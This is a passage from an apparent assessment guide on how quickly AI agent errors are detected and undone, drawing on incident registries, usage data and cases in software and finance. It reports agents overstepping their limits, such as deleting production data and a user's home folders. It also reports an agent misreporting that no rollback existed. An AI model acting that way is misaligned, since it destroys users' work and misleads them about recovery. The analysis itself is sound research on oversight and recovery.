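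Paul and Nandy included an incident only if its cause was documented and it had visibly affected users or alerted an on-call engineer. The company cases came from a small number of organisations. A business therefore can't use the 51 percent figure to estimate what share of its own agent's errors will be silent. Bajaj's similar figure of 53 percent is weak confirmation, since both samples leave out errors that nobody wrote up. Paul and Nandy's 4.2 days is a mean, so it isn't comparable with Bajaj's median of three days.

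### Missing errors and misleading averages

An error that nobody has found can't appear in a study of detection times. Suppose an agent starts work in January and makes ten errors a month. Staff find half of them within a day and the other half after a year. A reviewer at the end of June would see only the quick ones and conclude that the company finds errors within a day. Wu acknowledges that the study leaves out failures that were still undetected when it ended, so nobody knows how long a failure can go unnoticed.

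Nobody knows how many of an agent's errors remain undiscovered, whereas researchers in a medical trial can count the patients who haven't yet recovered. One way to estimate the number is to plant some harmless errors and count how many of them the staff find. If staff find 30 of 50 planted errors in a month, and also 90 real ones, the agent probably made about 150 real errors, of which 60 are still undiscovered. The estimate is too low if real errors are harder to spot than planted ones, as they may well be.

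A few very long cases can also pull the mean far above the typical case. If staff find nine errors after one hour each and a tenth after 30 days, the median is one hour and the mean is about 73 hours. ACFE's loss data show the same effect, with a median of $104,000 per fraud and a mean of $1,457,000.

The median describes how long a typical error goes unnoticed, but the mean is what matters for total harm if harm grows with time. When a few long incidents dominate, though, a sample's mean can be a poor guide to the true mean, because it depends so much on whether the sample includes one of them (Surfing Complexity, *MTTR*, 2024). In *Incident Metrics in SRE*, Davidovič used simulations at Google to show that mean times to recovery or mitigation are poorly suited to making decisions or tracking trends.

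The most useful figure for scoring an action type is probably the share of errors that staff find before the reversal window closes. In the example above, a 48-hour window makes that share nine out of ten, and it would be the same if the tenth error had taken a year to find. An assessor should still record the longest known case and estimate how many errors remain undiscovered, since each of those lowers the share.

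### How errors accumulate

Detection latency matters most when an agent repeats its mistake. The number of wrong actions is roughly the number of actions per day, times the share that the fault affects, times the days until someone stops the agent. If an agent performs 1,000 actions a day, spread evenly over 24 hours, and a fault makes all of them wrong, it will take about 83 wrong actions if someone stops it after two hours and 30,000 if someone stops it after thirty days. If the fault affects only 1 percent of actions, the totals are about 1 and 300, though such a fault is harder to notice.

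An agent keeps making errors after staff notice the fault, until they suspend it. If staff notice after two hours but need another day to trace the problem to the agent and suspend it, the 83 wrong actions become 1,083. The same delay adds only 3 percent to the thirty-day total. When a failure is silent, detection usually takes up most of the time. In Wu's system, it took ten to a hundred times as long as the repair.

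The time needed for correction also grows. At five minutes per correction, 83 wrong actions take one person about seven hours to correct, and 30,000 take 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Many of those corrections may no longer be possible. If each action can be reversed for seven days, then on day thirty only the latest 7,000 can still be reversed, and the other 23,000 are permanent.

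## How to use incident records and deployment reports

Most companies have too few documented errors of their own to estimate how quickly errors are found and how hard they are to undo, so an assessor will usually need published evidence too. Incident records describe what went wrong in particular cases, while deployment reports describe how people use agents in general, mostly when nothing goes wrong.

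| Source | What an assessor can learn from it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Incident registry | How an error happened and sometimes who found it and what they could restore | How often such errors happen |
| Study of responses to incidents | Which remedies organisations announced | Whether the remedies worked |
| A model provider's usage data | How many actions agents take, in which fields and with what oversight | Which actions were wrong |
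| Download counts for agent tools | Which tools are spreading | Whether agents call them |
| A company's own logs | Error rates and detection times for its own agents | How other companies' agents perform |

### Coding a record

Most incident records summarise a news story or a company's own account, so the assessor has to turn them into comparable fields:

- The sector depends on what the action affected. If a hospital's agent deletes a server, the record belongs under software operations.
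- The action type should name the effect and the route to correction, such as "deleting a storage volume through an API" instead of "database work".
- For detection time, the assessor enters a date for each of the five moments from error to containment that the source dates, and leaves the others blank.
- Recovery needs two entries, one for what the rules and systems guaranteed and one for what happened.

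The deletion on Railway shows why an entry should record both whether recovery was guaranteed and whether it happened. Wang and colleagues include what appears to be the same event, in which a coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. That is how long the deletion took, so it doesn't belong in the detection field. An assessor who read only this description might also conclude that the data were permanently lost. The entry should say that Railway recovered them, although nothing guaranteed that it would.

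### What gets into the public record

For the Agent Incident Registry, Kumar and colleagues searched 17 types of sources, including security advisories, court records and the press. They found 602 candidates and merged the duplicates, which left 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and September 2026. Each record had to have a source they could retrieve and a quotation that supported it.

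In 336 of the records, a generative AI system took the action itself, and 81 of those (24 percent) involved real harm. That share depends mostly on how events became public, as the figures for all 487 records show, so it is not a reliable estimate of how often agent failures do harm.

| How the event became public | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack outside a test | 110 | 92 |
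| Failure without an adversary | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability disclosed responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

If researchers published twice as many demonstrations next year, the share of records that involve real harm would fall even if agents were no safer. One research website supplied 75 of the 336 records, and none of those 75 involved real harm. Leaving them out raises the share from 24 to 31 percent, and leaving out the ten largest sources raises it to 40 percent.

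Differences in how incidents are disclosed can also make approval gates look more effective than the evidence shows. Among the 336 records, real harm occurred in 8 percent of those with an approval gate and 54 percent of those with a fully autonomous agent. But 23 of the 25 records with a gate came from disclosures or demonstrations, which rarely involve harm. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted every group in the full registry to the same mix of disclosure routes, the shares were 41 percent with a gate and 45 percent with a fully autonomous agent. Gates may well prevent harm, but this comparison can't establish that they do.

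Kumar and colleagues refuse to calculate failure rates from the registry because it has no denominator, such as the number of times agents ran. Its counts also depend on who publishes, people seldom report a control that worked, and one record may cover a single victim or thousands. Their employer sells agent-security products and might benefit from alarming rates, so the refusal is to their credit. That commercial interest could still have influenced which events they collected.

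The registry also holds fewer agent errors than its size suggests. The agent acted in 82 of the 92 failures that involved no adversary, but only 38 of those 82 involved generative AI. The rest involved other autonomous systems, mainly physical ones. Of the 38, 34 did real harm, which is too few to compare five sectors, especially since many of the 38 may belong to none of them.

Wang and colleagues' 695 incidents come from the AI Incident Database, which has 1,505 records, and the AIAAIC repository, which has 2,249. In 453 of these incidents, a person took part at each step, as in a conversation with a chatbot. The other 242 are closer to agent errors as defined here.

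AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database overlap little. Wang and colleagues compared the incidents with "agent" in their titles, 20 in AIAAIC and 16 in the AI Incident Database, and found only six in both. If the databases picked up incidents independently, this would imply about 53 such incidents in total (20 × 16 ÷ 6), of which the two together hold 30. But both rely on media reports, so they tend to include the same well-publicised cases and cannot include incidents that never became public. The true number is therefore probably higher than 53.

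Searching both databases by keyword also misses many relevant incidents. Wang and colleagues checked a random 280 of the 2,775 records that their search left out, and 23 belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed about 230 relevant incidents, or roughly a quarter of those in the two databases.

### Detection and recovery in the records

Wang and colleagues sort incidents into 12 failure modes, and an incident can have more than one. Four of the modes concern what happens after an error.

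| Failure mode | Incidents | Of these, at high autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or other people | 152 | 38 |
| People could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it | 60 | 54 |
| Someone tried to stop the agent or take over, and failed | 42 | 17 |
| The people affected could not undo the effect or get a remedy | 42 | 20 |

The second row is what one would expect, because agents can finish a consequential action before a person has time to react. But Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from the sizes of these counts, partly because the high-autonomy incidents are mostly recent, while the others go back as far as 2016.

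The small number in the last row also doesn't mean that people usually recover. Neither database has a field for whether anyone could undo the outcome, who bore it, or whether the agent needed approval before acting. Kumar and colleagues' registry has a field for reversibility, but too few sources report it for them to analyse.

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) examines how organisations and others reportedly responded to incidents. A language model extracted the responses from one news article for each of 9,705 entries, which came from the same two databases and an OECD monitor. It found classifiable responses in 6,893 entries. The shares below vary by database.

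| Reported response | Share of classified entries |
|---|---|
| Legal or regulatory action | 34–45% |
| Investigation of the incident | 30–43% |
| Restriction or withdrawal of the system | 20–25% |
| Financial or market measures | 13–16% |
| Denial or avoidance | 3–4% |

These figures cover all kinds of AI, and none is a recovery rate. The financial measures category comes closest, but it includes both compensation and steps such as removing a product from an app store. An announced step counts the same as a completed one. Newspapers are more likely to report that a company was sued than that an engineer restored a backup, so the corrections that matter most for agent errors may be largely missing.

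An assessor who relies on a single article may record the wrong outcome. After Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer about refunds, one entry listed the refund as not granted, while another included a tribunal's order that the airline pay about C$812. Before writing "no recovery", an assessor should look for later reports and note the date of the latest one.

### How many actions agents take, and of what kind

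Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the most detailed published figures on agents' actions. It covers 998,481 tool calls randomly sampled from Anthropic's public API, nearly half of them for software engineering. SaaStr, a publication for software companies, reports the exact share as 49.7 percent, compared with 4.0 percent for finance and 0.9 percent for legal work. In *Half the AI Agent Market Is One Category*, the investor Tan puts healthcare at 1 percent and describes logistics as another small field but gives no figure for it.

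About 80 percent of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and a person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 percent. About 8,000 actions in the sample (0.8 percent) appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. People may have been involved in a different share of these, because oversight may differ between routine and consequential actions. Oversight did differ with complexity, with people involved in 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on highly complex ones.

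Anthropic also studied how people supervise Claude Code, its coding agent, which by default asks before each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns (stretches of work before the agent stops), compared with 5 percent for users with around ten sessions.

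Anthropic attributes this to people watching the agent and stepping in when needed, instead of checking every step in advance. This is plausible, although experienced users may also interrupt more because they set harder tasks. The number of interruptions also isn't a count of detected errors. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent of interruptions), and another 17 percent of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

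Supervising an agent by watching it and stepping in when needed works well in programming, where people can often run the code to see whether it works. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort, so an assessor shouldn't assume that experienced users in those fields could supervise agents this way.

The 0.8 percent figure may be inaccurate because Claude classified the calls, and it judged each one separately. A call to delete a volume may look the same whether the platform keeps the data for 48 hours or not at all, and several reversible calls can together have a lasting effect. Because so few calls were classified as irreversible, even a low error rate could change the figure substantially. If Claude wrongly labelled just 0.5 percent of the reversible calls as irreversible, more than half of the 0.8 percent would be mistakes. If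 it made no such mistakes but missed half of the irreversible calls, the true share would be 1.6 percent.

Anthropic checked the classifications against internal data where it could, but privacy rules kept its staff from inspecting the underlying customer data. In manual checks, Claude sometimes labeled actions as having human involvement when they had none, so Anthropic treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds. But a customer's staff may review an action later without Anthropic seeing it. Some of the calls were tests, and Anthropic can't tell whether an agent's financial trades were real.

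The sample also covers only one provider's customers in late 2025 and early 2026, and it gives more weight to tasks that need many calls. A coding agent may edit files a hundred times before it deploys anything, which inflates software's share and probably lowers the share of irreversible actions.

A later Anthropic report covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. It can't replace the figures for the public API because it covers only one coding product. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published newer figures on irreversible actions or human involvement across fields.

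Software's share is even larger by other measures. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined 177,436 public tools that use the Model Context Protocol. Software development accounted for 67 percent of the tools and 90 percent of downloads. Tools that change something, rather than read or analyse it, grew from 27 to 65 percent of use between November 2024 and February 2026. If agents are making more changes, the share of irreversible actions may have risen too. However, Stein estimates use from downloads, which don't show whether an agent ever called the tool.

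### Why more incidents do not mean more risk

The number of public records in a sector equals the number of agent actions, times the share that go wrong, times the share of those errors that become public. The example below uses invented figures because nobody has published an error rate for either sector or a count of agent actions in logistics.

| | Software operations | Logistics |
|---|---|---|
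| Agent actions | 50,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Errors per 10,000 actions | 1 | 4 |
| Total errors | 5,000 | 400 |
| Share of errors that become public | 2% | 0.5% |
| Public records | 100 | 2 |

Software has 50 times as many records here, but an action in logistics is four times as likely to be wrong. Dividing the records by the number of actions makes the sectors look equally safe, because each has two public records per million actions. The assessor would also need to know how likely an error is to become public.

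The likelihood that an error becomes public probably differs between sectors. Security researchers test coding agents and publish what they find, and an outage at a software company may affect thousands of customers who complain online. A company that ships the wrong pallets can settle the matter with one customer, and neither has much reason to tell anyone else.

Incident counts should not affect a sector's score, but individual records are still useful. Even one well-documented case can show that an error is possible, how it escaped notice, and what made it hard to undo.

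### Missing data

When a source doesn't mention something, the assessor should enter "unknown", not "no". In Kumar and colleagues' registry, the sources for 390 of the 487 records don't establish what happened with any safeguards. Entering "no" for these records would suggest that 80 percent of the agents had no working safeguard, and there is no evidence for that. Similarly, Popchanovska and colleagues' model found no response in 2,803 entries, but some of those entries are articles that didn't describe an AI incident.

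When some values are unknown, the result should be given as a range. Suppose an assessor has 20 records of deleted data, of which eight ended in recovery, four did not and eight don't say. The recovery rate in these records is between 40 percent (if none of the unknown cases recovered) and 80 percent (if all of them did). Using only the 12 known cases gives 67 percent, but this assumes that the unknown cases recovered at the same rate. Kumar and colleagues use the same method for 113 records in which it is debatable who acted. The share of agent actions with real harm ranges from 27 to 42 percent, depending on how they assign those records.

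Detection times can be ranges too. If an agent made an error sometime after Friday's check and a customer reported it on Monday morning, the detection time could be anything up to about three days.

Every score also needs a confidence level, for which three grades are probably enough:

- **High:** a first-hand source, such as a court, a contract or the company itself, states the time or outcome for this action type.
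- **Medium:** only a second-hand report states it, or a first-hand source gives a range.
- **Low:** the assessor has inferred it from a similar action type or another sector.

Kumar and colleagues rate 457 of their records as high confidence and 30 as medium, based mainly on the source. They point out that a quotation proves only that the source made a claim, not that every detail is correct. A company's first-hand account of its error may still leave out how long the error went unnoticed.

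Assessors should record their confidence separately from the score. If an assessor moves every doubtful score toward the middle, a permanent action with poor evidence will look safer than it is. The assessor should instead keep the range of possible scores and work out which missing fact would narrow it. For example, if a platform keeps deleted data for 48 hours and staff notice deletions after one to five days, a deletion may be reversible or permanent. The assessor should report both possibilities and find out how often staff open the data.

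## Scoring software operations

About half of the agent actions counted so far are in software engineering. Engineers were undoing each other's mistakes long before agents arrived, so they have good tools for it. The actions to score are changing code, deploying it, deleting data and changing access rights. The tools work best on code changes and worst on changes to access rights.

### What each tool can undo

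Version control keeps every saved version of a codebase, so an engineer can usually reverse an agent's bad change with one command, however long ago it was saved. But it protects only saved work. Hapuarachchi (2026), in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, describes a user of the coding agent Aider who ran its undo command on a bad edit and lost their own unsaved work as well. Reversing a change also doesn't correct anything the code did while it was running, such as sending out wrong invoices.

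A staged release sends a new version to a small share of users first, which limits the damage if the version is faulty. Suppose a service handles 100,000 requests an hour, and the new version gets 1 percent of them for the first hour. If the version breaks every request, 1,000 requests fail instead of 100,000. But if it breaks only one request in 10,000, there is about a 90 percent chance that none of those 1,000 fails. The engineers then release it to everyone, and about 240 requests fail every day. Staged release therefore catches obvious faults well but often misses rare ones, or ones that only matter at the end of the month.

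Rolling back a deployment means running the previous version again. This works until the new version changes the stored data. If it splits customers' names into two columns and deletes the old column, the previous version will query a column that no longer exists, and rolling back may make the outage worse.

On Replit, a platform where an agent builds apps for its users, code and data can easily get out of sync in this way. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, a rollback leaves the database unchanged unless the user selects an extra option, and that option restores only the development database. The user has to restore the production database, which holds the live data, separately. Replit's agent can no longer modify the production database directly. However, according to Replit's guide to the two databases, publishing the app also deletes from the production database any tables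 or columns that the agent deleted from the development one. A deployment that does this should get the score for deleting data.

Backups need to be recent enough, not yet expired, stored where the same mistake can't reach them, and tested.

### Three reported deletions

The Railway deletion described earlier happened on Friday 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. The founder, Jer Crane, set out the timeline in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its credentials, which it tried to fix by deleting a storage volume. The deletion took nine seconds. Within ten minutes, Crane had noticed and was publicly asking Railway's chief executive for help.

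Recovery took much longer. Railway stored the volume's backups in the volume itself, so they appeared to be lost too. After more than 30 hours, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

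Railway eventually recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes Crane confirming this in a 27 April post, and Abdelwahab writes for Railway that the customer has all its data back. Their agreement is good evidence, since the two companies disagreed about much else. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident record with the same date, still lists "significant data loss". The lasting harm was probably the lost weekend and the work of merging the rebuilt bookings with the recovered ones.

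PocketOS was luckier than another Railway customer. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), the user antjanlaban reports deleting the wrong production volume through the same API on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent. The support forum later marked the thread as solved because it was inactive, so an assessor who counted solved threads as successes would wrongly include this one.

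It isn't clear why one customer got everything back and the other was told nothing could be done. Railway keeps disaster backups offsite even for customers who set up none of their own, so it may have been able to help both. Publicity may have made the difference, though nobody has confirmed that. Either way, an assessor in April 2026 should have scored a deletion through the API as irreversible, because Railway didn't promise that the data could be recovered. The score changed when Railway introduced the 48-hour delay, which it announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026).

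In the Replit case, SaaStr founder Jason Lemkin says that the agent deleted records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, apparently on 17 July 2025. After noticing the deletion, Lemkin almost gave up on the data because the agent told him that it had destroyed every version of the database, making a rollback impossible.

The agent's claim about the rollback was wrong. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces Lemkin's post of 18 July, in which he said the rollback worked, and a statement by Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, that the company had backups and a one-click restore. Masad said the agent hadn't had access to the right internal documentation. So discovery and recovery both took about a day at most. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that in hindsight the agent's claim was something to challenge.

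What Lemkin lost is less clear. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that he lost about 100 hours of work. SaaStr's account gives more than 100 hours as the time spent building the app before the deletion, so the real loss may have been much smaller. The AI Incident Database files The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) under an incident title that ends with "Loss of Production Data", although Lemkin got the data back.

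People at both companies were misinformed about whether they could recover their data. At PocketOS, the backups looked unavailable on Railway's dashboard, and at SaaStr, the agent denied that a rollback existed. This is dangerous when the reversal window is short, because someone who believes the data are gone may not try to recover them until the window has closed. The length of the window should come from the platform's documentation or staff, never from the agent that made the error.

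The Swedish case should not count as an agent error. On 14 October 2026, the newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished second season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* from a production company's server. Örn (2026), in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, notes that the broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a "technical breakdown" that day but knew nothing about an AI agent. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) also treats the agent's role as disputed.

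TV4 then investigated and found that a person had deleted the show and that no AI was involved (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*). *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) also reports that TV4 attributed the loss to human error and a failed backup. The raw footage survived, so editors are re-editing the season, and the premiere has moved from November 2026 to 2027.

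The case is still useful evidence that a company may not discover that its backup doesn't work until it needs it. It also shows that keeping the raw material doesn't save the work people put into it, which amounted to hundreds of days, according to Aftonbladet.

### How well recovery works in practice

Hapuarachchi looked for public evidence on recovery in 50 systems: 26 harnesses for coding agents (the software that runs the model and carries out its tool calls), 12 platforms that keep agents running for long periods, and 12 research prototypes. For each system, Hapuarachchi checked eight recovery mechanisms and looked for a report of somebody using them in real work. None of the 128 reports found were about the research prototypes. The run recovered fully in 19 reports and partly in 54, recovery failed in 45, and the outcome was unclear in ten.

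| Mechanism | Reports of real use | Full recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Resuming from a saved checkpoint | 27 | 1 |
| Logs that show what the agent did | 25 | 7 |
| Human approval or interruption | 22 | 7 |
| Rollback or undo | 15 | 1 |
| Compensation for effects in outside systems | 0 | 0 |
| All eight mechanisms | 128 | 19 |

Hapuarachchi warns against reading these figures as failure rates, and they do not show that rollback fails 14 times out of 15. For 98 of the 128 reports, the only evidence from users is issues on GitHub, a site where developers share code and report faults, and people rarely open an issue to say that something worked. The 128 outcomes also include only one for each combination of system and mechanism, so if a tool's users rolled back 10,000 times without trouble and one person reported a failure, the tool would probably appear as a single failed rollback. Some reports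 concern crashed runs in which the agent may have done nothing wrong.

The labels are also somewhat uncertain. Two AI models did the initial coding and agreed on how strong the evidence was in 298 of 400 cases. Hapuarachchi then checked every final label, but no second person did.

The study is more useful for showing how recovery fails. A user of Kilo Code, another coding agent, found that reverting undid the main agent's edits but not those of the sub-agents it had started. A user of Google's Gemini CLI clicked "allow always" to get a stuck installation moving, and the agent then deleted their home folders. Both mechanisms worked as their developers intended. So an undo button isn't enough to score an action as restorable. The assessor has to find out which files, databases and agents the button covers, and preferably test it on a copy.

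Logs did comparatively well, with no outright failures in 25 reports. A person can use them to work out what the agent changed and repair it by hand.

No harness or platform in the study could compensate for what an agent had already done in somebody else's system, for example by cancelling an order it had placed. Two could undo their own internal changes when a later step failed. Three of the research prototypes had tested compensation, but only on benchmarks. Hapuarachchi co-wrote a paper on one of the prototypes, which is designed for compensation, and so has some interest in finding a gap, but discloses this. If the finding is right, a person will usually have to arrange any compensation, and the score should include the cost of their time.

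### Outages and hidden flaws

A deployment that takes a service down is usually easy to detect. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, studied all 156 high-severity incidents between April and June 2025 in a Microsoft service that runs AI models for customers. The incidents were mostly timeouts, overloads and crashes, not agent errors, but they show how well monitoring detects failures of this kind. Automatic monitoring caught 115 of the incidents (74 percent) before a customer reported anything.

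That is better than the roughly 62 percent that Chen and colleagues' older data imply for Microsoft's generative AI services. But severe incidents are easier for monitors to detect, so the two figures don't show that detection has improved.

Restoring service often took more than a day. In April, a quarter of the incidents lasted more than about 32 hours from onset to mitigation, and in May a quarter lasted more than about 49 hours. Ranganathan and colleagues blame the increase on manual fixes. Engineers had to change code or configuration in 44 of the 156 incidents, and these fixes took longest because someone had to test them. In 75 incidents, engineers only watched until the problem went away. A company probably can't reverse every bad deployment within minutes unless going back to the previous version is enough.

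All 156 incidents produced an error code, as one would expect of severe incidents, so the 74 percent figure does not cover silent failures. Even among these incidents, some went unnoticed for longer because few people used the affected part of the service or because an alert was misconfigured.

A flaw in code that the team has merged into the main version can stay hidden for much longer. Suppose an agent changes a shop's discount rule and gets it wrong for 1 percent of orders. At 500 orders a day, five customers a day pay the wrong price. The page loads, the payment goes through, and the tests pass, perhaps because the same agent wrote them with the same misunderstanding. If a customer's complaint leads someone to find the error after 90 days, an engineer can reverse the change in minutes, but the shop still has 450 orders to correct and may have already closed its accounts for the quarter.

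Security flaws can take even longer to find because they may do no visible harm until somebody exploits them. Heartbleed, a flaw that a human programmer introduced into the OpenSSL encryption library, was in released versions for about two years before its disclosure in April 2014. Website owners could install a corrected version straight away, but they couldn't tell whether anyone had already used the flaw to read passwords from their servers.

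There isn't much reason to think that flaws written by agents are easier to find. An agent can write more code in a day than its colleagues can read carefully, and it won't remember six months later that it was unsure about a particular line. But a company can also have agents search old code for flaws, which could shorten detection times considerably. To estimate detection time, an assessor should take the last 20 or so serious flaws the company fixed and check in version control when each one entered the code.

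For hidden flaws, the reversal window should therefore refer to the effects of the code rather than the code itself. An engineer can still reverse a two-year-old change, although later code may depend on it. It may be too late, however, to correct a two-year-old invoice that the change made wrong.

### Access rights

How quickly a mistake with access rights is found depends on whether the agent gives too little access or too much. If an agent revokes access that an employee needs, the employee will complain as soon as they can't log in, and an administrator can restore it in a minute. If the agent gives too much access, no one usually reports it, as in the payroll folder example.

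Revoking access can also go unnoticed if a program was using it. For example, an agent cleaning up permissions might remove the account that makes the nightly backups. Unless someone has set an alarm for missing backups, the company may not find out they have stopped until it needs to restore something. By then, an error that was minor and easy to correct has caused a permanent loss of data.

The PocketOS deletion depended on access that was too broad. The agent used a token, a stored credential that works like a password, which Crane had created to manage web domains without knowing that it could also delete production data. Abdelwahab responds that Railway offered narrower tokens, but concedes that its set-up process steered people towards the broadest one. A person gave the token too much access, and this did no harm until an agent found the token in an unrelated file. An agent that grants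 too much access would create the same kind of hidden risk.

Access also seems to have been decisive in the outage involving Amazon's Kiro agent, which was working with an engineer's elevated access. Wang and colleagues describe the outage second-hand, so their account supports medium confidence at best. They report that the service was down for thirteen hours, though people may have noticed the outage within minutes.

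Expiry dates are a simple way to limit how long a wrong grant of access lasts, though they don't undo a disclosure. If every grant ends after 30 days unless somebody renews it, an unnoticed error lasts at most 30 days, provided that people don't renew everything automatically. Railway's newer connection for agents works somewhat like this, with short-lived tokens and a step where the user chooses which projects to open.

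### Scores for software operations

Some action types need more than one row because the same action can be easy or nearly impossible to notice. The times are estimates for a company with ordinary monitoring. A company should use its own records instead where it has them.

| Action type | Usual detection route and time | Reversal window | Residue | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code change that visibly breaks something | Tests or users, within minutes or hours | No fixed limit for saved code | Little, unless the agent overwrote unsaved work | Medium |
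| Code change with a hidden flaw | Complaint, audit or security research, after weeks to years | No fixed limit for the code; often already closed for its effects | Wrong records, wrong charges or leaked data | Low |
| Deployment that causes an outage | Automatic alarm, usually within minutes or hours | Until the new version changes stored data | Failed requests, and any messages or charges already sent | Medium |
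| Deletion of data in daily use | People who need the data, within minutes to a day | 48 hours for a volume on Railway; elsewhere, until the last good backup expires | Entries made since the backup, downtime and manual work | High for Railway's window, medium for detection |
| Deletion of rarely used data | The next person who opens it, after weeks or months | The same, so often closed before anyone notices | Possibly all of the data | Low for detection |
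| Granting too much access | Access review or misuse, after weeks or months | No fixed limit for the grant; none for what someone has already read | Disclosed information, and anything done with the access | Low |
| Revoking access that a person needs | The person, within minutes or hours | As long as an administrator can restore it | Lost working time | Low |
| Revoking access that a program needs | Alarm for a missed job, within a day; without one, possibly months | As long as an administrator can restore it | Whatever the program failed to do, such as making backups | Low |

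## Scoring finance

A financial error often leaves money or shares with someone else, and the rules of regulators, exchanges and payment networks determine whether the sender can get them back. These rules make reversal windows easier to look up than in software operations, though several types of action have no reversal window. An engineer can usually reverse a bad change to the company's own code without asking anyone.

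There is little public evidence on agent errors in finance. The best-documented case from 2025 or 2026 is a mistaken token transfer by an experimental bot, and no comparable account from a bank or broker has emerged. Three earlier errors by people and conventional software provide better measurements of how fast errors are found and how hard they are to undo.

### Three analogues

None of these errors was made by an AI agent. The figures come mainly from the SEC's 2013 order against Knight Capital, the court rulings on the Revlon payment, and the Financial Times' February 2025 report on the $81 trillion credit.

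| Analogue | What went wrong | Time to discovery | Amount recovered | Time to recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 (older software) | Obsolete code sent millions of unwanted share orders | Within the 45 minutes it took to stop the orders | Trades in six of 154 stocks cancelled; Knight lost over $460 million | Same day for the cancelled trades |
| Citigroup's Revlon payment, 2020 (people) | Staff sent lenders about $894 million instead of $7.8 million in interest | The next day | Nearly $400 million voluntarily, and the other $500 million or so after a lawsuit | More than two years for the disputed part |
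| Citigroup's $81 trillion credit, 2024 (people) | Staff credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280 | 90 minutes | Everything, since no money left the bank | Several hours |

The larger of Citigroup's two errors was about 90,000 times the size of the Revlon error, but the bank corrected it the same day because it only had to change its own ledger. The Revlon money was in other people's accounts, and some of the recipients believed they were entitled to keep it.

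Both Citigroup errors also got past human checks. Three people approved the Revlon payment, and all of them misunderstood which boxes in the software would keep the loan principal inside the bank. In the other case, one employee entered the amount, a second approved it, and a third then noticed that the bank's balances looked wrong. People who approve an agent's payments could easily make the same mistakes.

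### Securities trades

Trading errors tend to surface within minutes because the exchange confirms each trade almost immediately and trading software continuously updates the firm's holdings, profit or loss, and amount at risk. If an agent buys 10,000 shares instead of 1,000, the extra shares show up on a trader's screen and may exceed a limit.

Finding the cause can take longer. Shortly before 1 August 2012, Knight installed new software on seven of its eight order-routing servers. The eighth still had old code, which the new orders accidentally activated, and it kept trading because it did not track which customers' orders had already been filled. Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which activated the old code there too. By the time they stopped the trading, the firm had made more than 4 million trades.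 Knight eventually lost roughly $10 million for each minute of trading.

Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the fault before the market opened. But the firm hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. An assessor should therefore check who receives a warning and what they do with it, not just whether the software produces one.

Some trading errors don't exceed any trading limit. An agent might buy $2,000 of the right fund for the wrong client. The firm's total holdings look correct, and the error may go unnoticed until one of the two clients reads a monthly statement.

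Once someone finds a bad trade, they can rarely have it cancelled. *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*, a rule from FINRA, which oversees US brokers, covers off-exchange trades in listed shares. Under this rule, FINRA's officers should generally act within 30 minutes of learning of an erroneous trade, or by the start of trading the next day in extraordinary circumstances. The main exchanges have similar rules, which normally give a member 30 minutes from the trade to request a review.

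Most trades during normal market hours can't be canceled. Exchanges keep trading within a band around each share's recent price, usually 5 percent either way for large companies, and a trade inside the band normally stands. This restriction is fairly recent. FINRA (2022) proposed limits on when a trade could be reviewed, as part of the filing that made a pilot version of the rule permanent. If the band runs from $38 to $42 and an agent buys ten times too many shares at $41, the firm owns those shares.

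Exceptions apply if, for example, the price bands weren't available or trading in the share had been halted. FINRA will also cancel a trade outside the band if a broker's technology fault caused it and the broker certifies that the fault was genuine. The rule doesn't specify whether an agent's misunderstanding of an instruction counts as a technology fault.

Outside normal hours, a trade can be cancelled only if its price is far enough from the last sale. For a share that last sold at $40, the threshold is 10 percent, so a purchase at $43 stands and one at $44 qualifies for cancellation. The threshold rises to 30 percent for events involving 20 or more stocks. In Knight's case, the exchange cancelled only trades at least 30 percent away from the opening price, so 148 stocks were left out. For shares that don't trade on an exchange, *11893. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in OTC Equity Securities*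 notes that FINRA has historically cancelled trades only in very limited circumstances.

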